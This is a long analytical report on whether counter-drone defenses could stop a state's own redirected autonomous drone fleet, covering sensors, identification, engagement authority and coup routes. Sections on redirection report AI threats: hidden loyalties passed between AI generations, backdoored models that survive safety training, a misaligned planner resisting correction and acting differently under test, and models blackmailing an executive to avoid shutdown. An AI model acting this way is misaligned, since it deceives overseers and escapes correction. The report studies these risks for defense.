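# Counter-drone defenses against a state's own autonomous fleet

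## How a counter-drone defense works

A counter-drone system is a set of sensors, software and weapons used to find, identify and stop uncrewed aircraft. Armies, police forces and airports buy these systems to protect themselves from enemy or criminal drones. Whether the same equipment would protect people from a redirected fleet depends first on how it works against an ordinary enemy. A redirected fleet is a state's own military drones, working as built but pursuing aims that their lawful command did not set. A leader, an intruder or a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) could redirect a fleet.

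### The drones

A drone's range and guidance matter more here than its size, speed or altitude, because they determine where it can strike and which defenses can work against it. The US military sorts drones by weight and altitude into five groups, from Group 1 (under 20 pounds, flying below 1,200 feet) to Group 5 (over 1,320 pounds, able to fly above 18,000 feet). In *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a paper for the British defense institute RUSI, Watling and Bronk (2024) call these groups unhelpful in operations. Size, speed and altitude do not reliably show what a drone is for.

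Quadcopters with a human pilot are at the small end of the range. The DJI Mavic 4 Pro, a Chinese camera drone that costs under $2,500, flies for 51 minutes at up to 54 miles per hour, and its pilot can stand more than 20 miles away, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. Soldiers in Ukraine use Mavics to watch the enemy and drop grenades. The first-person-view drone is a faster racing quadcopter with a warhead, and its pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. It typically costs less than $500, carries about four pounds of explosive and reaches some 12 miles. Most first-person-view drones take commands by radio, but newer versions trail a fiber-optic cable instead, or carry software that keeps the drone on its target after the link breaks.

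One-way attack drones carry a warhead over much longer distances and are destroyed when they hit. The best known is the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia now builds by the thousand. It is driven by a propeller, has a top speed of about 115 miles per hour, carries a warhead of up to 100 pounds and has flown more than 700 miles. It normally flies itself along a route that its crew programmed before launch, fixing its position by satellite navigation and by inertial sensors, which measure the drone's own motion.

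Some uncrewed jets are as large as crewed aircraft. China's Jiu Tian weighs 11 tons and can reportedly carry as many as 100 smaller drones more than 4,000 miles, according to The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site. Counter-drone systems mostly do not address machines of this size. Watling and Bronk leave Groups 4 and 5 to traditional air defense, the radars and missiles that also engage crewed aircraft. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a cost study for the US Congress, does the same. A state's own fleet may well include drones of all these sizes, so counter-drone equipment would address only part of a redirected fleet.

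### From detection to defeat

A defender has to detect a drone, identify it, decide what to do, and defeat it before it arrives. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. Detection is often the hardest step, according to *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Radar sends out radio waves and measures their reflections. It has the longest range of the common sensors, about six miles against a small drone by the Congressional Budget Office's conservative estimate. It works at night, tracks many objects at once and can guide a weapon. But air-defense radars normally filter out slow objects so that the crew can concentrate on jets and missiles, and loosening the filter to detect drones fills the screen with false returns. Hills and buildings also block the beam, so a low-flying drone shows up late.

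Radio-frequency sensors detect the signals between a drone and its pilot from up to about 2.5 miles away. The better ones also match the signal to a known drone model and locate the pilot. The sensors are cheap, and most Russian and Ukrainian soldiers carry one. But a drone that follows a stored route or is controlled through a fiber-optic cable may emit no radio signal for them to detect.

Cameras show a drone's shape, and often its payload, better than any other sensor. They reach about two miles in good light, and heat-sensing infrared cameras reach about 1.3 miles. Fog, rain and smoke shorten both ranges.

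Sources disagree about using microphones to detect drones. The Congressional Budget Office considers them less practical for widespread use because background noise interferes with them and each network needs careful training for its location. Watling and Bronk rate them very reliable for first detection and remarkably cheap, and Ukraine tracks Shaheds across the country with microphones on cell-phone towers. The assessments probably differ because they consider different drones, since a Shahed's engine is loud and distinctive. A single microphone gives a drone's direction but not its distance.

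Because the sensors fail in different conditions, defenders use them in sequence. A microphone or radio sensor gives the drone's direction, and then a camera with a laser rangefinder, or a short burst of radar, locates it precisely enough to aim.

Identification means working out what a drone is doing and whose it is. To work out what it is doing, Watling and Bronk recommend comparing its transmissions, flight path and silhouette. A drone that hovers and transmits steadily is probably on reconnaissance, while one that flies fast and straight with few transmissions is probably on its way to a target. To determine whose it is, a defense uses identification friend or foe, the signals, codes and records that distinguish its own side's aircraft from hostile ones.

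Crews sometimes mistake harmless objects or friendly drones for threats, and sometimes dismiss real attacks. In February 2026, US border officers in Texas fired a laser at what may have been a party balloon, and two weeks later the US military shot down a drone that turned out to belong to the border agency (Scoles 2026, *The Pentagon tests lasers and microwaves against drone swarms*). In January 2024, an attacking drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. Radar had detected the drone, but the crew dismissed the return as too distant, too slow, or possibly birds or trash, according to the official investigation cited by Pettyjohn and Campbell.

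The decision to fire belongs to whoever holds engagement authority. Command software supports that person by merging sensor data, assigning targets and passing orders to the weapons, but it can also delay firing. At American bases in Iraq and Syria in 2023 and 2024, soldiers had to work through as many as 14 menus and clicks on 1990s-era software before they could launch an interceptor. A later U.S. Army account of an exercise describes replacement software that shows on one screen what used to take twelve.

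The part of the system that stops the drone is the effector, and there are four families of defense:

- Jamming drowns a radio or satellite-navigation signal in stronger noise, while spoofing sends a false navigation signal that the drone accepts as real.
- Directed-energy weapons damage the drone with a beam, either laser light or high-power microwaves.
- Guns, missiles and interceptor drones, which ram, net or explode beside another drone, destroy or disable it physically.
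- Passive protection, such as nets, shelters, dispersal and decoys, shields or hides the target without firing at anything.

After an active defense fires, the crew checks the result and, if the drone is still coming, starts again.

### One drone approaching an air base

The best-documented recent case is that of the 2nd Brigade Combat Team of the US Army's 10th Mountain Division, which defended eight bases in the Middle East against Iranian-made drones. Few of its soldiers had trained for this. An officer whose battalion defended al-Asad air base in Iraq told Defense One (2024) that he had artillerymen, medics and infantrymen but no air defenders.

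Suppose a Shahed-136 flies straight at such a base at 115 miles per hour, or a mile every 31 seconds. The base's radar detects it at 12 miles, as al-Asad's could. The crew takes two minutes to track it, identify it and fire, which is the upper end of the range Pettyjohn and Campbell report for the brigade. Suppose also that the interceptor flies three times as fast as the drone. The shorter ranges in the table come from the Congressional Budget Office and matter only if the first shot misses.

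| Distance from base | Time to impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 miles | 6 min 16 s | Radar detects the drone |
| 8.2 miles | 4 min 16 s | The crew fires |
| 6.1 miles | 3 min 12 s | The interceptor reaches the drone |
| 2.5 miles | 1 min 18 s | Radio sensors are in range, but this drone transmits nothing |
| 2 miles | 1 min 3 s | A daylight camera can show it |
| 1.5 miles | 47 s | A fixed jammer is in range |
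| 1.3 miles | 41 s | An infrared camera can show it |
| 550 yards | 10 s | A handheld jammer is in range |
| 300 feet | 2 s | A net launcher is in range |

In this example, detection to interception takes just over three minutes. The crew has three minutes left for a second attempt, and everyone else has time to reach a bunker. Army Times' *Make counter-drone training as routine as marksmanship* (2024) reports similar timing for the brigade, with the whole sequence often taking under four minutes.

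But most of the brigade's radars reached only four miles. At that range, after the same two minutes of work, the drone would be within 300 yards of the base, five seconds from impact. A crew that fired after 30 seconds could still hit it a little over two miles from the base. Another Iranian drone, the Quasef, flies at 230 miles per hour, so every time in the table would be half as long.

In October 2023 the crew at al-Tanf, a base in Syria, had to confirm a target visually before firing. That took too long, and the first of two drones struck the base. The crew's brigade then changed its rules so that the crew could treat an object as hostile without visual confirmation if it was in airspace where no American aircraft belonged and was heading for the base at the speed and height of known enemy drones. By Pettyjohn and Campbell's count, the brigade shot down 93 of about 115 drones in under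 four months, and the base at al-Asad, which had flat land around it and better radar, stopped 39 in a row.

### What the design takes for granted

The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of defending a typical base, a square five miles on a side. The fullest version costs $74 million and includes 4 radars, 12 combined radio sensors and jammers, 4 interceptor systems, 16 handheld jammers and command software to connect them. This is a reasonable purchase against the threats its buyers have in mind, but the defense relies on assumptions that might not hold against a redirected fleet.

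One assumption is that the drone is foreign or criminal. Under the brigade's rule, the crew compared each object with what they knew about where American aircraft belonged and how enemy drones usually flew. A state's own drone that leaves its base on an approved route looks friendly on both counts, whatever it is about to do. The weapons work no matter who owns the target, as the border agency's lost drone shows. The assumption is built into the records and firing rules, which people can change, but probably not in the two minutes they may have.

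Designers also expect the defense to have more shots than there are attackers. The brigade mostly faced one or two drones at a time, and the largest single attack it faced consisted of five Shahed-136s, 15 minutes apart. Pettyjohn and Campbell admire what the brigade did but conclude that its manual, one-at-a-time process will fail against larger attacks. The Congressional Budget Office also acknowledges that a big enough attack could overwhelm even the $74 million version, which is called saturation. Newer weapons may raise the limit. Scoles describes a June 2026 demonstration in which a microwave prototype brought down 12 drones at once.

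The same assumption extends to where attacks happen. Interceptors were so scarce that the brigade moved them among its eight bases almost daily, which works only if attacks are small and infrequent. The Congressional Budget Office treats each site as independent and the threat as local, so it estimates that defending 100 bases costs 100 times as much as defending one. But a national fleet might strike many sites on the same day, and most of the people it could threaten live outside military bases.

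The remaining assumption is that the defender's own network and commanders can be trusted. Watling and Bronk want air base defenses joined to national and alliance-wide air defense, and Pettyjohn and Campbell want AI to speed up identification and firing. Both proposals make sense against a foreign enemy because shared data and faster software give defenders more time to respond. But they could also leave the drones and the defenses against them dependent on the same network, software and officers. A single fault or takeover could then disable several supposedly separate safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. A steel net over a doorway avoids this problem, but a radar-guided interceptor that waits for an order from headquarters may not.

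A counter-drone defense can therefore help against a redirected fleet only if it meets four conditions:

1. It treats the fleet's drones as targets, despite their friendly codes, markings and flight plans.
2. Its way of stopping a drone works on military designs, which may resist methods that defeat a shop-bought quadcopter.
3. There is enough of it, in the places under attack, for the number of drones that arrive.
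4. It is in the hands of people, and runs on systems, that whoever redirected the fleet does not control.

Failing to meet any one of these conditions leaves people exposed. For example, a base with a thousand interceptors has no active defense against its own side's aircraft if the crew will not fire on them. How hard the conditions are to meet depends a good deal on who or what redirected the fleet and how much of the command system that person or program controls.

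## How a state's own drone fleet could be redirected

### What counts as redirection

In a redirected fleet, the drones work properly and still take orders, but the orders serve someone else's aims. Most of the ways a military's weapons can hurt its own people are not redirection in this sense.

Malfunctions can kill, but they do not build on one another toward a goal, and a crew that recognizes the fault can switch the system off. In 1991 a software timing error stopped a Patriot missile battery from intercepting a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites both cases as examples of unreliable weapons.

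An enemy who takes control of a single drone in flight gains only that aircraft. The drone's owner still commands the rest of the fleet and can use its defenses to shoot down the captured drone.

Mutiny is harder to distinguish from redirection. In an ordinary mutiny, the soldiers who operate the weapons decide to disobey, so its leaders can use only the weapons they can recruit people to operate. When a fleet is redirected, one order may send many drones against a new target whether or not the soldiers around them agree. The two overlap if a drone still needs a willing pilot, and the people under attack would face the same drones either way. The difference mainly affects how large the attack can become and how much warning anyone gets.

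The head of state is a difficult case because in many countries he or she is also the lawful commander of the armed forces. An illegal order from a president would arrive through the proper channel with valid codes, but it would still count as redirecting the fleet because the president has no legal authority to give it. People may disagree about what the law allows, especially in a constitutional crisis, and a drone crew or an air defense crew might have to take a side before any court rules. The definition also leaves out a state whose laws allow its ruler to use drones against citizens. Those citizens would need protection just as much and would face many of the same problems in getting it.

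### Four routes to a coup with military AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes four ways a state's own drone fleet could be redirected. The report was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. It mostly considers future systems: AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, planning and hacking, and drones and robots that can fully replace soldiers. The report argues that a coup today needs soldiers to cooperate, and that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. A coup carried out with machines might not need soldiers' cooperation.

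The simplest route is a flawed command structure, in which the military builds its AI to obey one person. In Forethought's example, tension rises between two powers and the military rushes to buy AI-controlled robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

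Redirection of a drone fleet would be difficult to prevent by design alone. Military AI today follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. An AI that replaced those operators would need to refuse unlawful orders, even when a commander insisted they were lawful. But officers may not want a weapon that could also refuse a legitimate order in wartime. Forethought would rather spread control of military AI among several officials, so that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup.

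An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve the military but actually serves someone outside the chain of command. Forethought considers a senior executive at a leading AI company the most likely culprit. If AI systems help to build their successors, an executive could have each generation pass a hidden loyalty to the next, until it reached the systems that the military buys. Military inspectors might not know how to find a loyalty that their supplier knew how to hide, though Forethought accepts that detection will improve too. The worry has some experimental support. CNAS recounts that researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained models that behaved normally until they met a particular trigger, and that the hidden behavior survived later safety training.

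An intruder could also take over military AI by hacking it. The threat a counter-drone defense would face depends on how much the intruder would then control. Forethought expects that an intruder would disable some systems and seize and use others. The intruder could gain control of more weapons if many of them shared the same software, and so the same weaknesses. In April 2025 Forethought judged that existing systems were neither autonomous enough nor widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup.

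In a secret build-out, someone with exclusive access to very advanced AI uses it to design and manufacture a new force in secret rather than redirect an existing fleet. Defenders would still have to stop hostile drones, but they would have less reason to hesitate because those drones would probably lack the national military's codes and flight plans. A head of state who abused military purchasing to equip a personal guard would be an intermediate case, since the guard's drones would be new but might carry genuine military codes.

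### An AI that already has access

In all four routes, a person ends up giving the orders. A misaligned AI might redirect the fleet without a person's orders. It could get the access it needs legitimately, if a military buys it and connects it to sensitive systems.

Misalignment can develop during training without anybody tampering with the system, according to CNAS. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. It had learned the wrong goal, and nothing in its training had exposed the mistake. A military system might similarly learn to win engagements regardless of whether they started a larger war.

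A fleet's planning system is misaligned if it has learned to attack the wrong things. An unreliable planner might send one drone to the wrong place, but a misaligned one might keep sending drones there and work against attempts to correct it, which would make misalignment a form of redirection and not just another malfunction. Greater capability usually reduces mistakes, but it may only make a misaligned planner better at finding the wrong targets. Such a planner may also perform well in tests and then act differently in combat, where conditions are new.

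How much a misaligned AI could do depends on its access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the AI testing organization Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, compares such an AI to a disloyal employee. It defines an insider as having authorized access and taking actions that damage national security, whether intended or not. On this view, the AI would not have to break in, because it would already have authorized access.

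AI's access to military systems is growing. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the US military now runs AI models on its classified networks, and its general AI service, GenAI.mil, has reached over 1.3 million users. AI systems reportedly help to identify and rank targets during live operations. None of this gives AI command of a drone fleet. An AI that recommends targets would still need officers to approve them, although a busy officer might approve many of them. An AI inside the software that sends drones their orders would have far more control.

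For now, militaries generally do not give AI systems the authority to act on their own. CNAS describes analysis systems with limited access to data and planning systems that cannot carry out their own plans. It expects growing pressure to loosen these limits, because planning systems are more useful when connected to command systems. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

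The evidence that models would misuse such access is weaker. In an Anthropic experiment, leading models in a simulated company regularly blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. Critics called the scenario contrived, and as of March 2026 CNAS reported that misbehavior had been more severe in experiments than in actual use. Pistillo and colleagues also caution that behavior in hostile tests may not carry over to deployment. Good behavior in tests may not carry over either, because models tend to behave better when they believe they are being tested.

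The table compares the five routes. Its last column matters for the fourth condition a defense must meet, which is that whoever redirected the fleet does not also control the defense.

| Route | Who gives the orders | Does it redirect an existing fleet? | Would the same party control the counter-drone defenses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Head of state or senior commander | Yes | Probably, if one chain of command runs both |
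| Secret loyalties | Someone outside the chain of command, such as an AI executive | Yes | Possibly, if the defenses use AI from the same developer |
| Hacking | An intruder | Yes | Possibly, if the defenses share software or networks with the drones |
| Secret build-out | Whoever built the new force | No | Not unless that person also commands the military |
| Misaligned AI with authorized access | The AI | Yes | Possibly, if the AI also helps to run air defense |

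### What there is to redirect

A redirected fleet can be no larger than the fleet that exists, and governments announce far more drones than they have. For example, the United States' Drone Dominance Program, which mainly buys cheap one-way attack drones, aims to acquire more than 200,000 small drones by 2027. It chooses suppliers through competitions called Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly the candidate drones. The first led to orders for about 30,000 drones, and the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 more after the second, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*. These total less than half of the goal. Ordered drones don't join the fleet until they are delivered, and even then they may stay in storage for years.

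The drones are improving quickly. In the first Gauntlet, only 24 percent flew 10 kilometers (about 6 miles). In the second, about half a year later, all 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometers (about 9 miles). At that range, a fleet turned on its own country could threaten the town next to its base, or the capital if it was stationed there, but someone would have to move the drones before they could strike anywhere else.

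The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal 2027, about 240 times the $225.9 million the group received in fiscal 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The group took over from Replicator, an earlier program to acquire thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. The entire request was for research and development money, which Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, a Pentagon planner, said can buy equipment but typically does not buy a large quantity of any one thing. Even if fully funded, the request would therefore not have translated directly into a fleet of a known size.

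Congress has not provided that sum and probably will not. Only $1 billion was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. After the November 2026 midterm elections, McDougall judged in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (2026) that such a bill was probably no longer an option. Senate Republicans made a last attempt at a $350 billion package, but by November 19 the party had lost hope of passing it, Santaliz reported in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (2026). Four days later Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, said Congress had run out of time to pass it, according to Beinart's *Coons* (2026).

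The group may still get a smaller sum. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its spending bill, lists an additional $3 billion for the group. If that comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, the total would be about 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted. As of late November, Congress had not settled the final budget.

In a redirected fleet, the software that commands many drones at once may matter more than the number of drones. An operator gives a task to a group, and the software divides the work among the drones. Breaking Defense reported that Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting chief financial officer, told reporters the autonomous warfare group was testing these "orchestration tools" with companies. The variety of equipment now offers some protection. The second Gauntlet alone involved 23 models from 19 companies, and a fault or hidden loyalty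 in one would not necessarily affect the others. If the same software commanded all 23, a fault or hidden loyalty in that software could affect every model.

An autonomous fleet could remove people from the chain of command. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that no commander could give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers. Armies divide into battalions and smaller units because human attention is limited. Swarms of robots could organize themselves differently. That would be useful in a war, but it could also remove the officers between a general and a soldier, who can question orders.

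Comparable totals are harder to give for China, Russia and Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine use up one-way attack drones every day, so annual production is a poor guide to how many either has at one time. The types of drone they use are better known. Most first-person-view drones at the front have a human pilot, while Russia's Shaheds follow stored routes without one. A Shahed does not choose its targets, so by a strict definition it is not autonomous, but whoever controls its route decides where it goes. According to CNAS, China's military has been looking to build large language models into its command and intelligence systems. That integration could matter more for redirection than any single aircraft.

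### The case that this is still far off

A skeptic can reasonably say that no military yet has the fleet these scenarios need. Forethought's routes assume that autonomous weapons are widely used, and militaries are usually cautious about automating the decision to kill. Procurement is slow even when money is available. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had committed only half of an earlier round of reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. The committee also criticizes the military for applying the lessons of recent wars slowly and incompletely.

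The strongest protection for now is probably that most small drones still need a pilot. A plot to fly 1,000 drones at once, with one pilot each, would need 1,000 people. If each of them had an independent 1 percent chance of refusing and warning outsiders, the chance of no warning would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If software let each operator direct 50 drones, the plot would need only 20 operators, and the chance of no warning would rise to about 82 percent.

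Real soldiers do not decide independently, and a plotter would choose loyal pilots, tell them as little as possible and perhaps claim that the targets were terrorists. The true odds of keeping a large plot secret are therefore better than 1 in 23,000. But the example leaves out the people who charge the batteries, attach the warheads and set up the launchers, and even a drone that needs no pilot usually needs them. Still, a plot becomes easier as it needs fewer people, and the software that militaries want is meant to reduce the number needed.

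The skeptic therefore has good reason to doubt that an AI or an intruder could suddenly take over an entire American fleet today. There is less reason to doubt that a commander could redirect drones if his own crews cooperate, since that needs no new technology. The skeptic's case is also weaker for drones like the Shahed, because one crew can launch several without a pilot for each. The case may also weaken as the fleet grows and needs fewer people. The Pentagon has made speed a stated priority, and counter-drone equipment that a government buys now may still be in service by then.

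### Three test cases

The number of hostile drones varies widely, so the following sections consider defenses against three cases. The numbers are illustrative and count every drone under hostile control, though many might be in storage when an attack begins.

The smallest case involves one unit's drones, perhaps a battalion's 300 small attack drones. The unit's commander could redirect them with willing crews, or an intruder could if the drones shared one control system. Most would have to launch within about 9 miles of their targets. The rest of the military, including nearly all of its air defenses, would remain under lawful command. Still, past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, as Forethought notes, so 300 drones near a parliament could matter more than thousands at a distant base.

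In the second case, only one service's drones are redirected. If the United States reached its goal of 200,000 drones and divided them equally among the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, each would have 50,000. The service's chief might redirect them, or a misaligned AI might, if it were in command software that only that service used. The other three services could still respond, but how well might depend on which service's drones were redirected. An army, for example, may own many of the ground-based defenses that protect bases and cities, and whoever redirected its drones might then control those defenses too.

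In the largest case, someone or an AI redirects all 200,000 of the country's small drones, along with any long-range drones and uncrewed jets it owns. A head of state could attempt this through the ordinary chain of command. The maker of an AI that every service relied on could also attempt it, as could the AI itself if the military had connected it to the national command network. Local police, private owners and foreign allies might still have their own defenses, but people could not count on the military's defenses anywhere.

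## Whether the defenses would treat friendly drones as targets

Air defense crews normally do not fire at aircraft they have identified as friendly. A redirected drone might still pass as friendly, because most identification checks establish whose drone it is, not what it is about to do. The defenses would therefore treat the state's own drones as targets only if someone with the authority to declare them hostile did so before they arrived.

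### How a defense recognizes its own side

Larger military aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that answers coded questions. The current American and NATO version is Mode 5, which the Pentagon's weapons-testing office assessed in DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*. It works roughly as follows:

1. Before takeoff, the ground crew loads the current secret code into the transponder. The code changes on a schedule.
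2. When a defense's radar detects the aircraft, a second radio, the interrogator, sends it an encrypted question.
3. The transponder sends back an encrypted reply, after a short random delay that keeps the replies of neighboring aircraft from overlapping.
4. If the reply is valid, the defense's command software marks the aircraft as friendly.
5. If no valid reply has come and the crew is about to fire, the interrogator asks one last time. The transponder answers this "lethal interrogation" even if its own crew left it on standby.

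A missing reply does not prove that an aircraft is hostile, because it may be civilian or have a broken transponder. The equipment has also had faults. After a 2013 exercise with 272 flights off the US East Coast, DOT&E found that the Patriot missile system and the Navy's Aegis ships could not make full use of the lethal interrogation. Some command systems could not pass their Mode 5 results directly to others over the military's data network. The services were planning fixes.

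Many small friendly drones carry no equipment that identifies them as friendly, and some look similar or identical to enemy models, according to the U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a field manual that the Army has since revised. Crews instead rely on an airspace plan, which lists who may fly where, and a live picture of the aircraft in the area. Divisions and brigades send out both, but some battalions lack the software to receive the picture and depend on a higher headquarters to describe it to them. Radio sensors can also help guess a drone's model by comparing its signal with a library of known signals.

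| Check | What it establishes | How a redirected drone would look |
|---|---|---|
| Coded transponder reply | The drone carries a current code | Friendly, at least until the code changes |
| Shared position track | Its own side reports it at that position | Friendly, if its operators still report it |
| Airspace plan | Someone approved the flight | Friendly while it keeps to an approved route |
| Library of radio signals | The drone's make or model | Friendly, if only the state's own forces fly that model |
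| Location and flight path | Where the drone is and where it is heading | Suspicious once it approaches a place it has no reason to visit |

A crew's weapon control status determines what it may do with the result. A commander sets this status for an area, a weapon or a type of aircraft. Under "weapons hold," the crew may fire only in self-defense or on a higher order. Under "weapons tight," it may fire at drones it has identified as hostile. "Weapons free" is the most permissive status, but even then the crew may not fire at a drone it has positively identified as friendly. A commander who suspects the state's own fleet therefore has to change what counts as friendly, because moving every crew to "weapons free" would not be enough.

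### What would still give a redirected drone away

A valid code shows that someone with access to the codes prepared the aircraft. If a general redirects a fleet through the ordinary chain of command, the usual ground crews load the usual codes. If an intruder or a misaligned AI changes a drone's target after takeoff, the transponder keeps answering as before. Lawful authorities could change the codes early, but they would have to get the new codes to every aircraft still under their control and keep them from the redirected aircraft. Any aircraft they missed would then appear unknown to the defenses.

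Small drones without transponders may be easier to treat as targets, because only the airspace plan marks them as friendly, and it stops doing so once they leave their approved route. This helps a defending crew only if the plan was drawn up honestly and the crew can see it.

Location is probably the best evidence left, and the American brigade in the Middle East came to rely on it when visual confirmation took too long. A government could go further and declare a no-fly zone around a parliament or a power station, where crews would treat every drone as hostile because of its location alone, whatever code it sends.

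A rule of firing at every stray drone works where friendly drones rarely fly. If they wander into the zone around a parliament once a year, the crew there would shoot down one a year. But suppose a military base's own drones make 1,000 flights a month, and one flight in 200 strays from its plan because of wind, a fault or a late change. The base's crew would shoot down five of its own drones a month, and might wait decades for a redirected one.

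The zone also has to be large, because a Shahed covers 3.8 miles in the two minutes a crew may need before firing. A zone with a four-mile radius covers about 50 square miles. In a capital city, that area might well include an airport, a barracks and a police drone unit. All of them would need exceptions, and each exception would again require the defenses to tell friendly drones from hostile ones.

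Nobody is on board a drone, so the only losses from a mistaken shot are the machine and whatever the debris or a stray round hits. Commanders could reasonably accept more mistaken shots at drones than at crewed aircraft, provided that air-defense crews can reliably tell the two apart.

### Who can order the crew to fire

Engagement authority, the right to order a defense to fire, is separate from identification authority, the right to decide what an object is. Under the U.S. Army manual, a brigade has to settle who holds identification authority before the fighting starts. Against a redirected fleet, identification authority matters first, because authority to engage hostile drones doesn't cover drones still identified as friendly.

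A unit can delegate engagement authority to junior leaders. This lets them respond faster but raises the risk that they shoot down their own side's drones, and the manual leaves commanders to balance speed against that risk.

A December 2025 Pentagon policy gives local commanders in the United States more freedom to act quickly against drones, according to *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet from the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called. The policy, which replaced about ten older memos, lets commanders act beyond a base's fence line, has them judge a threat by the "totality of circumstances," and deliberately omits detailed criteria for when to engage. A commander who saw friendly-looking drones attack the next base would probably have room under this policy to treat those approaching his own as a threat.

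A base commander would have less legal authority to protect the town outside than the base itself. A lawyer for the drone industry's trade association told Altman and Newdick (2026), in *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*, that the law behind the counter-drone policy lets the military defend its installations and missions but does not put it in charge of policing domestic airspace. In a real attack, a commander might fire first and leave the legal argument for later. But it would be unwise to rely on every commander doing so, particularly if their superiors insisted that the drones were on a lawful mission.

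There is little public evidence on how long a military would need to reclassify its own drones as hostile. If an operator had to relabel each drone by hand at ten seconds apiece, 300 drones would take 50 minutes. A commander could instead declare a whole type of drone hostile with one decision, but someone would still have to recognize the attack, reach a person with identification authority, convince that person, and get the order to the crews. If each of those four steps took five minutes, the order would take 20 minutes to arrive.

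A small drone flying at 60 miles per hour reaches a target nine miles away in nine minutes, so the first wave would land before the order came. A Shahed-type drone launched from 100 miles away would take 52 minutes, which leaves about half an hour to shoot at it. The five minutes allowed for convincing a superior may be too short. An attack by friendly drones would at first look like an accident, a software fault or an enemy trick, and the crew at Tower 22 in Jordan had trouble believing in even a real enemy drone.

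Most of this delay disappears if the government has decided in advance when crews may fire, as with a no-fly zone. But crews then have standing permission to shoot at their own side, which militaries have spent decades trying to take away.

### When defenses have hit their own side

The best-studied cases are the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, US Patriot units fired on 11 occasions during the invasion of Iraq. In nine, they successfully engaged ballistic missiles. In the other two, the Patriot's software misclassified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

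The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found several problems. Mode 4, the predecessor of Mode 5, had performed very poorly, as it had in training exercises. The batteries were also badly connected to other radars and headquarters, so a crew could be "very much alone." The system was designed for heavy missile attacks and fired largely automatically, although there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

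Hawley also points to crew training as a cause. The Patriot community had taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Training consisted mostly of routine drills, and crews had not learned that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. The same trust in the system could lead a crew to hold its fire against a redirected fleet because the screen shows the drones as friendly.

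Two aircraft were lost in some 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, and the Army still considered that unacceptable. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the identification system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control over firing. Better identification and safe corridors would also protect a redirected drone as long as it behaved like a friendly one. More operator control could either protect the drone or help stop it, because a soldier who can keep the software from shooting at a friendly aircraft could also, given the right equipment and rules, overrule a label that shows an attacker as friendly. The board wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios with unbriefed surprises, and an attack by drones with friendly codes would be a good one to include.

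Air defenses still sometimes shoot down friendly aircraft. In early March 2026, Kuwaiti defenses mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during combat with Iran, and all six crew members survived, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. The Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired, not a ground battery, but The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* could not confirm this independently. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) points out that both types of jet carry identification equipment that should have prevented the mistake. CENTCOM opened an investigation. The case is only partly comparable to a state defending against its own redirected fleet,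 because the defenders belonged to an ally.

The Texas case is closer because the drone belonged to another part of the US government, Customs and Border Protection. The military shot it down with a LOCUST laser near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from El Paso. The agencies involved did not quite admit the error in their joint statement, which described a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace, as Funk and Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Our heads are exploding*. Lawmakers identified the drone's owner, and US officials later confirmed it to Altman and Newdick.

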